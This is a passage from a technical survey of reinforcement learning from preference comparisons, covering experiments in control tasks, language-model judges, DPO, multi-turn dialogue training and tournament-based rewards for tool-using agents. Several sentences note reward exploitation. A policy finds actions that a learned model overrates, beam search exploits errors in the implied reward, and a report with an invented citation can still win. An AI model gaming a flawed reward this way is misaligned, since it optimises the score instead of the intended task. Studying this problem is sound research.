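When the environment is deterministic and the policy's later choices are fixed, this ranks the actions in each state correctly. The best policy is then stable, meaning that a small shift towards a worse action gets corrected. Random later choices can disturb the ranking. In 300 small, randomly generated problems with deterministic environments, Yu found that 2.1% of action pairs were ranked incorrectly.

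When outcomes are random, the update, like other methods that maximise the win rate, can prefer an action that wins often but has a lower average reward. In a bandit test where one arm won 90% of comparisons but had a lower average, all 20 runs settled on the wrong arm. So did all 20 runs of GRPO, a popular algorithm that uses numerical rewards but rescales them within each group. An update proportional to the reward chose correctly every time, although it was less reliable when the rewards were a thousand times larger.

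### Tests in six environments

Yu ran the study alone, using small neural networks and simulators that can restart from a chosen state. A program computed almost all the labels from the true reward, so the tests mainly show whether the method works without knowing the sizes of rewards. Yu pre-registered the tests, decision rules and predictions for the main claims, which makes the results more credible. The draft also lists the predictions that failed and the bugs found during the study.

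The table gives average final scores, over 10 runs unless marked. Higher is better, and Acrobot scores are negative because each step subtracts a point. SPO is the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, and PPO is a standard algorithm that is trained on the true rewards and has its own critic.

| | Comparisons | Comparisons with critic | Reward model, then PPO | SPO | PPO with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
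| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 1,310 | 4,488 |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 2,564 | 1,761 |
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 205 | 102 | 235 (longer training) |
| Acrobot | −128 | −86 | −208 | −126 | −82 (5 runs) |

The critic clearly helped on HalfCheetah, but the difference on Hopper could be due to chance. The reward model and the version with the critic did about equally well on HalfCheetah, given uncertainties of more than 500 points on each. The reward model did significantly worse on LunarLander, where it correctly predicted only about 70% of the comparisons, against 99% on HalfCheetah, so rewards for single steps seem to describe LunarLander poorly. Yu recommends checking this accuracy before training on a learned reward.

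PPO's critic probably accounts for much of its lead on HalfCheetah. Access to numerical rewards isn't the main reason, since GRPO with true rewards, assigning credit at each step in the same way, scored only 1,622 there. GRPO and learning from comparisons didn't differ significantly in any of the four environments, although Yu could establish equivalence only on LunarLander.

On HalfCheetah, assigning credit to each step mattered far more than whether the feedback came as true rewards or comparisons. In a smaller test with five runs, comparisons scored −39 with whole trajectories and 1,094 with individual steps, while true rewards scored 2 and 1,123. Assigning credit to each step made little difference on Hopper, CartPole and Acrobot. On LunarLander, the average score was 151 with whole trajectories and 262 with individual steps, but the whole-trajectory results varied too much to be sure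 of a difference.

In the last environment, a small maze with a locked door, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The method using comparisons at each step succeeded in every run and learned roughly as fast as PPO, while SPO was 22% slower. CartPole was too easy to show differences between the methods.

Yu also tried assigning credit using only a learned model, without the observed results. On HalfCheetah, this version learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps and then declined to 798. The model's accuracy at predicting comparisons stayed at about 67% throughout, so tracking it would not have revealed the decline. The policy had found actions that the model overrated, the problem direct methods are supposed to avoid.

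### Fewer labels and wrong labels

Eight trajectories make 28 pairs, so comparing every pair at every step takes about 10 million labels over 3 million steps of HalfCheetah, with 1,000 steps per episode. Yu found that comparing all pairs only at every tenth step, and giving the steps in between the same credit, kept 99% of the final score. Comparing one random opponent at every step used slightly more labels but kept only 81%, because a single result is weak evidence of how good an action was. The version with the critic kept only 77% of its score with comparisons at every tenth step, although Yu had predicted that it would need fewer labels.

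Even a tenth of the labels is about a million comparisons, or about 37,500 rankings if a judge ranks all eight trajectories at once.

The effect of wrong labels depends on which ones are wrong. If a judge reverses 25% of answers at random, the average update shrinks by half while the noise stays the same. On LunarLander, this cut the score without a critic from 262 to 70, but the version with a critic still scored 259. Errors concentrated on nearly equal pairs hardly affected either version, because the judge still labelled clearly different pairs reliably. Favouring whichever item came first also did little harm, since the order of presentation is unrelated to the actions. But the critic did not always protect against bias. On Acrobot, the average score with a critic fell from −86 to −177 when the judge chose the first item whenever it was unsure, and two of the ten runs failed.

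### Language models as judges

To see how real judges behave, Yu asked two of Google's language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, to assess written descriptions of lunar landings. Each description covered an episode from one moment to its end. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the true reward, with ties counting as half right.

| Judge | Scoring each from 0 to 10 | Ranking the whole group | Comparing two |
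|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

Scoring fell 7 to 10 points behind ranking, largely because the scores bunched together. Of the 2,046 descriptions, Flash gave 731 a score of 9 and 274 a score of 0, so half the pairs it scored were ties, while its rankings almost never had ties. The stronger model was better at ranking but slightly worse at scoring.

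Agreement of about 65% is low, but some of the disagreement isn't the judges' fault. When only one of the two landers had crashed, both judges ranked the pair correctly every time. When one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the reward in only 62–66% of pairs. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, but the simulator didn't award the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't cover this.

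### Training with a language-model judge

Yu then trained policies on Flash-Lite's rankings alone. The lander had to come down on the left half of the pad, a requirement the usual reward does not include. Before training, Flash-Lite ranked the left landing higher in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side.

The first training attempt failed completely. In all five runs, the lander crashed in every episode from start to finish. An untrained policy nearly always crashes, so the judge mostly had to compare one crash with another, which the check had not covered. The descriptions also left out the lander's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. Yu added these details and ran five new runs. The results are averages over the end of training:

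| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | On the left, excluding crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the usual reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| PPO with a penalty for ending on the right | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Comparisons computed from the reward with the penalty | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Language-model judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | n/a |
| Language-model judge, fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

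In all five runs, the policy learned from the judge a requirement that the usual reward didn't include. But the landing rate was far below the 80% Yu had required for adding more runs, so the experiment stopped there.

Yu attributes the gap to the judge's poor accuracy on nearly equal crashes. That accuracy was about 53% with either set of descriptions, so it can't explain why the second attempt did so much better than the first. On clearly different crashes, the fuller descriptions raised accuracy only from 74% to 78%, which seems a small change for such a large difference in results. The remaining 43% of episodes ended at the time limit. In some of these, the lander may have been standing on the pad with its engines still firing, which the judge had no basis for rating lower.

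## Experiments with language models in conversations and tool use

Yu's last experiment used a language model as the judge, but a language model can also be the learner. Its actions are then tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time. A 300-token answer is a sequence of 300 choices, yet standard training from human feedback treats the whole answer as one action.

### A whole response as one action

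The model receives a prompt and writes two responses, and a judge picks the better one. This is close to a contextual dueling bandit, with the prompt as the context and each possible response as an arm. The responses don't affect the next prompt, which comes from the same pool each time.

The classical version of this training is only partly a bandit method. As Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues explain in *From r to Q* (2024), the reward model gives the finished response a single score, but the reinforcement learning algorithm trains every token, using its own estimates of how a partial response will turn out.

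The training objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that this penalty makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. Under the penalty, the best policy always has the form

$$\pi(a\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\, e^{\eta f(x,a)},$$

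where $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Any policy that could be the best one therefore gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the reference model. With $\eta = 1$, a response that the reference model writes 1% of the time keeps a probability between 0.37% and 2.7%. The learner can't abandon a response because of a few unlucky comparisons. In the example of Chen and colleagues, a learner that trusted its fitted reward got stuck because it never tried the better action.

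In each round, the judge compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. The learner refits its estimate of the preferences to all the answers so far, then adopts the policy that would be best if the estimate were exact. The algorithm is called greedy for this reason, although the policy still chooses its responses at random. The regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, which is about 14 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds, ignoring other factors. The result also covers cyclic preferences, where the goal is a penalised version of the von Neumann winner. In simulations, the greedy algorithm did about as well as more complicated ones.

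The regret here is the shortfall on the penalised objective, so it doesn't include the loss from bad responses that the penalty makes the learner keep. The proof covers only single responses, and the bound contains a factor of $e^\eta$, which is about 22,000 at $\eta = 10$, so the guarantee means little when the penalty is weak.

Some recent work on reasoning still treats each response as one action, which gets a single judgment however long the derivation is. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) train a language model to reason before it compares several responses to the same problem, and use its comparisons as rewards. This outperformed both reward models that output a single number and rule-based answer checkers.

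### A reward for every token

The same response can also be treated as a trajectory. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gives the response $y$ to prompt $x$ a hidden score of $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum with one term per token:

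$$\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues showed that when the policy is the best one for some token-level reward $r$, the term for each token equals $r$ plus the change in value, $V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, where $s$ is the text before the token and $s'$ is that text with the token added. A token therefore gets credit for improving the prospects of the response. The values in the middle cancel when the terms are added up. The value of the prompt is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the comparison.

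Here is a small example. A response has two tokens, first A or B and then C or D. The reference model chooses each at even odds, and $\beta = 1$. The response AC has a hidden score of 1 and the other three have 0. The best policy then implies these rewards:

| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| AD | 0.26 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| BC | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
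| BD | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

AC correctly scores exactly 1 more than the other responses. Token A gets more credit than B, although neither scores anything by itself, because C can follow A to complete the good response. An ordinary reward model could divide the 1 between A and C in any way and still fit every comparison, as with grasping and pulling in the drawer example. Here the division is fixed because the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 1.

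This only works if the learner has the scores of all four responses, but real data cover a tiny fraction of possible texts. If the judge had only compared RRL with RLR, for example, DPO would make the same mistake at step 3 as Contrastive Preference Learning. Because different texts never lead back to the same state, any correction has to come from the network treating similar texts alike. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO can represent any token-level reward, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy, but whether it learns the right one depends on the data.

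To test this reading, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer wondered whether to negotiate a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary and planted two errors, an offer of $250,000 and a management position. The implied rewards singled out the tokens containing the errors and barely changed for the rest. This is encouraging, because the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. But the researchers showed only selected examples, did not report how often the rewards identify errors, and call for a larger study.

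Rafailov and colleagues' second test used beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable ones. If the token reading is right, this is a search for high reward, and the rewards of early tokens should help predict which beginnings are worth keeping. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary generation, with GPT-4 as judge on 256 prompts. With more than five, the summaries became very long and won less often, which they interpret as the search exploiting errors in the implied reward. The gain is consistent with the token reading, but it doesn't show that the implied reward credits the right tokens.

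This interpretation also explains why the preferred responses often become less probable during training. The implied reward, averaged over tokens sampled from the reference model, starts at zero and must become negative as the policy moves away from that model. If the reference model was first trained to imitate the preferred responses, their implied rewards fall too. As with Contrastive Preference Learning, the loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' implied rewards.

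Later authors describe the evidence cautiously. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of models that write database queries, cites Rafailov and colleagues for the claim that the reward reaches key tokens "to some extent". The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes methods that assign credit to individual tokens explicitly. One of these, Token-level DPO, was a response to DPO limiting drift only for the response as a whole.

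### Better replies and better conversations

In a conversation, the user speaks between the model's turns, and the model can't control what the user says. The state is now the transcript, the action is a whole reply, and the transitions are random.

The simplest approach is to have a judge compare two replies at each turn, but the better-looking reply can lead to a worse conversation. When a chatbot doesn't have enough information to answer well, a direct answer may look more helpful than a question about what the user needs. The judge can't tell which is better without seeing what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, add the example of a seller asking too high a price, which may look like a mistake on its own but work well as the opening of a negotiation.

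Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) compares finished conversations. Its Q-value for a reply is the probability that the resulting conversation will be preferred to an opponent's, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The opponent starts from the beginning rather than from the same point in the transcript, so a reply is judged against all the conversations the model could have had, including those that diverged at the first turn.

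The opponent is the current policy itself. If $\mu$ is the reference model, $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty and $\eta$ now the step size, each update sets

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \mu(y\mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta Q(x,y)}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, if one reply's Q-value is 0.2 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise by about 22%, ignoring the pull back towards the reference model. With exact Q-values, the policy converges to the penalised von Neumann winner, and the distance between them shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. This guarantee applies to the latest policy, whereas the guarantee for Swamy and colleagues' self-play method applies to the average over training.

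The version for language models approximates this in four steps:

1. The current model holds two conversations from the same starting prompt.
2. A preference model, trained in advance, estimates the probability that the first conversation is better than the second.
3. A critic predicts the final result from the transcript at each turn. A reply gets credit for how much it improves on the prediction.
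4. The model makes replies with positive credit more likely, subject to the penalty for drift.

The critic gives one value per turn, so credit reaches individual replies but not the tokens within them.

### Teaching a simulated student

The main test, Education Dialogue, has no numerical reward. A teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student and has to discover how the student prefers to learn, such as through class discussion. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the training conversations and labelled the preferences between them. The teachers were two older Google models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

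For comparison, the researchers also trained teachers on preferences between single replies, where the judge had to consider each reply's likely effect on the conversation. In another method, they fitted a reward model to comparisons of whole conversations and trained on its scores. The table gives win rates over 1,000 conversations, with Gemini Ultra as judge. MTPO-τ is a variant whose self-play uses a mixture of the current model and the reference model.

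| Teacher | Against supervised training only | Against single-reply training | Against the conversation reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation reward model, 770M | 84% | 55% | – |
| MTPO-τ, 770M | 91% | 72% | 71% |
| Conversation reward model, 3B | 90% | 82% | – |
| MTPO-τ, 3B | 96% | 93–95% | 86% |

(The two printed entries for one pairing differ slightly, which is why it has a range.)

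Another baseline compared replies by rollout, continuing the conversation to the end after each reply before asking the judge. With a smaller model as judge, this baseline won only 48.5% of comparisons against training on single replies without rollouts. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates from rollouts become out of date as the model changes during training. The baseline also compared each reply only with alternatives from the same point in the conversation.

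The same judge's results also violate strong stochastic transitivity. Training with the conversation reward model beat single-reply training 60% of the time, and single-reply training beat the supervised model 84% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would then require training with the conversation reward model to beat the supervised model at least 84% of the time, but it won only 79%. The gap may be noise, since each entry averages over three training runs per method. If it is real, a single score per teacher can't describe this judge's preferences.

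In a second task, selling a car, the reward is known because it is the sale price. MTPO averaged 57.1 on the benchmark's scale when trained on comparisons computed from the prices, against 58.4 for an ordinary algorithm trained directly on the prices. When both methods relied on a model fitted to preference data, MTPO scored 58.6 and the method using a reward model scored 53.2. Comparisons of whole conversations can evidently train a small model almost as well as numerical rewards. But language models played the student, the customer and the judge, so the results don't show how people would respond.

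### Two endings for one conversation

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, get credit to a single reply without a critic. Their method, REFUEL, repeats these steps:

1. The current model talks with a simulated user until the end of the conversation.
2. The method goes back to a randomly chosen turn $h$, where the model writes a different reply $y'_h$ in place of $y_h$ and continues to the end.
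3. An existing reward model scores both conversations.
4. The model changes the relative probability of the two replies to match the difference between the scores.

The last step minimises the squared error in

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h\mid s_h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y'_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'_h\mid s_h)}\right] \approx r(\text{first}) - r(\text{second}),$$

where $s_h$ is the shared transcript and $\eta$ the step size. If $\eta = 1$ and the scores differ by 0.3, two replies with even odds should move to about 57% and 43%. The user may react differently in the two endings, so one score difference is noisy, but on average it equals the difference between the Q-values of the two replies.

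This method compares actions by rollout, an old approach whose main practical obstacle was returning to an earlier state. A chatbot can do that by rereading the first part of the transcript. The method uses numerical scores for the conversations, so it doesn't learn directly from comparisons.

The table compares REFUEL with three versions of REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same kind of update. These baselines help test separately whether the model should practise on its own conversations or recorded ones, and whether it should learn from only the last reply or from any reply. All four methods started from a model with 8 billion parameters. In the first column, another language model plays the user, and the figures are averages over five turns. In the other two, the user's questions come from existing datasets and don't depend on the model's replies. Percentages are comparable only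 within a column.

| Earlier turns come from | Learns from | Simulated user | Fixed questions, UltraInteract | Fixed questions, Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations | Last reply | 51.5% | 70.4% | 79.6% |
| Recorded conversations | Any reply | 54.2% | 34.4% | 78.6% |
| The model itself | Last reply | 54.2% | 73.4% | 80.2% |
| The model itself (REFUEL) | Any reply | 56.6% | 79.6% | 82.8% |

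When the model practised on its own conversations, learning from any reply added 2.4, 6.2 and 2.6 points in the three settings. These are the most direct measurements here of how much finer credit assignment helps in conversations. Each win rate in the first setting comes from 500 test conversations, so it is uncertain by about two points at any one turn. The gain of 2.4 is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing because the other two settings also showed gains.

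With recorded conversations, the effect of finer credit was inconsistent, and on UltraInteract the win rate fell by more than half. Finer credit therefore does not replace training in the situations that the model's own replies create. The effect of that training also depends on the turn. With the simulated user, the method that learned only from the last reply in recorded conversations won 60% of comparisons at the first turn but 48% at the fifth, while REFUEL rose from 55% to 59%. A much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, did better on average (61%), but REFUEL overtook it at the fourth and fifth turns.

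Gao and colleagues also proved that REFUEL can match any policy whose conversations and replies the training data cover, if the regression is accurate. Only differences between replies matter, so the model doesn't have to learn how good the conversation is overall at that point.

### Why scores stop separating good runs

An agent that uses tools produces longer trajectories. It writes reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Tasks such as planning a trip have no answer key, so developers often use a language model to score each run.

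Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, argue that having a judge score each run fails as the agent improves. The runs for a given request become similar and their scores crowd together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When they had the judge score the same runs repeatedly, its scores for a single run varied about as much as scores between different runs.

GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the spread of the scores within the group. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 become advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and so do scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. If the first set differs only by chance, GRPO trains the agent on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

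ArenaRL compares pairs of runs for the same request. The judge receives the reasoning, tool calls and final answer of both runs, along with a list of criteria. It scores each run, then scores them again with their order reversed, and the run with the higher total wins.

### Tournaments for agents

Comparing every pair in a group of $N$ runs takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues tested five formats:

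- In a round robin, every run meets every other.
- In anchor-based ranking, every run meets only the anchor, a run in which the agent always chose the most probable token. This is cheap but says little about how the other runs compare with each other.
- In a Swiss system, runs with the same record so far meet in each round.
- In double elimination, a run drops out after two losses. The first pairings are random.
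- In seeded single elimination, an anchor-based ranking first decides the seeds. The top seed then meets the bottom seed and so on, and losers drop out. Runs that leave in the same round are ranked by their average scores.

Seeding matters because in a random bracket the two best runs can meet in the first round, and the loser then ranks no higher than a poor run that lost at the same stage. The researchers trained an agent with each format in groups of eight, tested each agent on 250 travel requests, and measured its win rate against runs by a strong commercial model.

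| Format | Comparisons for 8 runs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

All five formats clearly helped, but their order is less certain because, with 250 requests, each win rate is uncertain by about three points. Seeded elimination does need fewer comparisons than a round robin, and the saving grows with the size of the group. For 16 runs, it takes 30 comparisons instead of 120.

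The final ranking then becomes a reward. The best run has rank 0 and the worst has rank $N-1$, and

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

In a group of eight, the advantages are always 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22 for the top half, and the negatives of these numbers for the bottom half. The best run gets 1.53 whether it is far ahead or only slightly better, so ranking still amplifies noise. Ranking helps only if the judge's comparisons are more accurate than its scores. In Yu's landing experiments they were, except on nearly equal failures.

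### What ArenaRL gained

The main experiments started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had first been trained to imitate good runs. For travel planning, ArenaRL used groups of 16. The second benchmark, Open-DeepResearch, requires research reports based on web searches. Many runs on it exceeded the model's context length before producing an answer, and its win rates count only finished runs. GRPO and the related method GSPO both learned from scores for single answers.

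| Training | Travel: win rate | Research: finished | Research: win rate when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4% | 32% | 16.7% |
| GRPO with scores | 16.4% | 17% | 25.2% |
| GSPO with scores | 17.2% | 21% | 25.2% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 99% | 64.3% |

Training on scores barely improved travel planning. Much of the gain on research tasks came from learning to finish them. ArenaRL also led on writing tasks without tools, averaging 80.3 against 73.6 for GRPO.

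These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking. The judge for GRPO and GSPO scored only the final answer, while the judge for ArenaRL was given the whole run, so ArenaRL's lead could come partly from the extra information. One of the two models that judged the final tests had also supplied the comparisons during training. Zhang and colleagues found that the judges agreed with people 73.9% of the time, so the improvement probably doesn't reflect only one judge's preferences.

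Larger groups raised the travel win rate, from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually good run and gives a finer ranking.

### Repeated tournaments for research reports

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) holds several shuffled tournaments among eight runs for the same research question. In the simpler version, runs compete in pairs, and each winner gets a point and advances. In the other, the judge picks the best two out of four. The method adds up each run's points over all the tournaments and rescales the totals so that the best run gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then adds 1 if the run followed the required format, and GRPO uses the result as the reward.

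A knockout tournament among eight candidates takes seven judge calls, so three tournaments take 21, while comparing every pair takes 28. The table shows Deep Research Bench scores for a model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 32.1 before training. GDPO rescales the score for each criterion separately.

| Reward | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per run, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
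| Separate scores for each criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Separate scores for each criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs compared | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best of ten tournament settings | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Average of ten tournament settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |

The best tournament setting led the strongest baseline by 4.4 points at the later stage, but the average setting led by only about one. Scores also vary erratically between settings. With groups of four, the score after 1,100 steps was 53.6 with two tournaments, 46.0 with three and 50.3 with four. There is no obvious reason for a third tournament to lower the score so much, and each result comes from a single training run, so differences of several points may be chance. The tournaments do seem to match the full set of comparisons with less training time, since using three cut it from 89 to 68 hours.

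Yang and colleagues note that the rewards don't identify particular factual errors, missing evidence or flaws in reasoning. If a report wins despite an invented citation, the citation gets the same credit as everything else in the report.

### Telling failed runs apart

Running a project's tests is a better way to judge a software agent's changes than asking a language model. But if all eight attempts in a group fail to fix a bug, they all get a reward of 0, which provides GRPO with no training signal. This happens even though one attempt may have found the faulty file and nearly repaired it, while another searched in the wrong place throughout.

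Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use comparisons to fill this gap. In their Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the model being trained also acts as the judge:

1. The tests divide the attempts into passes and failures.
2. The model compares pairs of failed attempts by how much useful progress each made, and says whether its preference is slight, clear or strong. It sees the actions and their results, without the agent's private reasoning.
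3. A Bradley–Terry model turns these answers into scores, with stronger preferences counting for more.
4. The method ignores scores close to the average and converts the rest into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, which it adds to the test result.

A passing attempt still gets 1, so a failed attempt can't be worth more than a success, however promising it is. With eight failures, the method makes 20 comparisons instead of 28. The judge also sees a correct solution that the agent never had, so the extra information comes partly from that solution and not only from the model's own judgment.

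Under GRPO, the limit of 0.15 doesn't always keep the effect of the bonuses small. If every attempt in a group failed, GRPO divides by the small spread of the bonuses, which makes the advantages as large as in a group with both passes and failures. Algorithms that subtract an average without dividing keep these advantages small.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the method raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps, and from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 34.4% to 35.5%. The rate also rose in all three settings on a second set of issues, in one case from 6.3% to 8.1%. The gains are small, and the reported error margins cover variation between repeated tests of the same trained model, not between training runs.

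In a control with random bonuses in the same range, the success rate was 30.9%, almost the same as without bonuses, so the gain depends on which attempts get the bonus. Comparing only the successful attempts gave 32.0%, and comparing the failed ones as well gave 33.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the failures, where the tests provide the least information.

### Where the credit goes

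| Method | What the judge evaluates | Smallest unit with its own credit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference Optimization | Two responses | A token, if the data and the network's generalisation allow it |
| Multi-turn Preference Optimization | Two conversations | A reply, through the critic |
| REFUEL | Two conversations with the same beginning, by score | The reply where they diverge |
| ArenaRL | Runs in a group | The whole run |
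| Tournament-GRPO | Runs in a group | The whole run |
| Behavioral Self-Rewarding | Attempts with the same test result | The whole run |

ArenaRL's judge reads every tool call and may identify a pointless search, but it can only respond by lowering the whole run's rank. Training then makes all the agent's actions in that run less likely, including the good ones. In Behavioral Self-Rewarding, an attempt can have 40 steps. If the agent finds the right file at step 5 and breaks the code at step 30, both actions get the same bonus or penalty. As with the crude credit rule, correcting this requires varied runs, which may partly explain why larger groups helped ArenaRL so much.

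The ablations in the three agent studies change how runs are ranked or how ranks become rewards, but they always assign credit to the whole run. They show that good rankings help, but they don't measure how much better an agent would learn if each step got its own credit. REFUEL's results suggest a gain of a few points for conversations of up to five turns. The gain could be larger for an agent that makes 40 tool calls, because a single judgment would cover many more actions.

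REFUEL's approach is also harder to apply to such an agent. If the agent has edited files, rereading the transcript isn't enough to return to an earlier step, because the files have to be restored too. And a website may have changed by the time the agent tries a different search.
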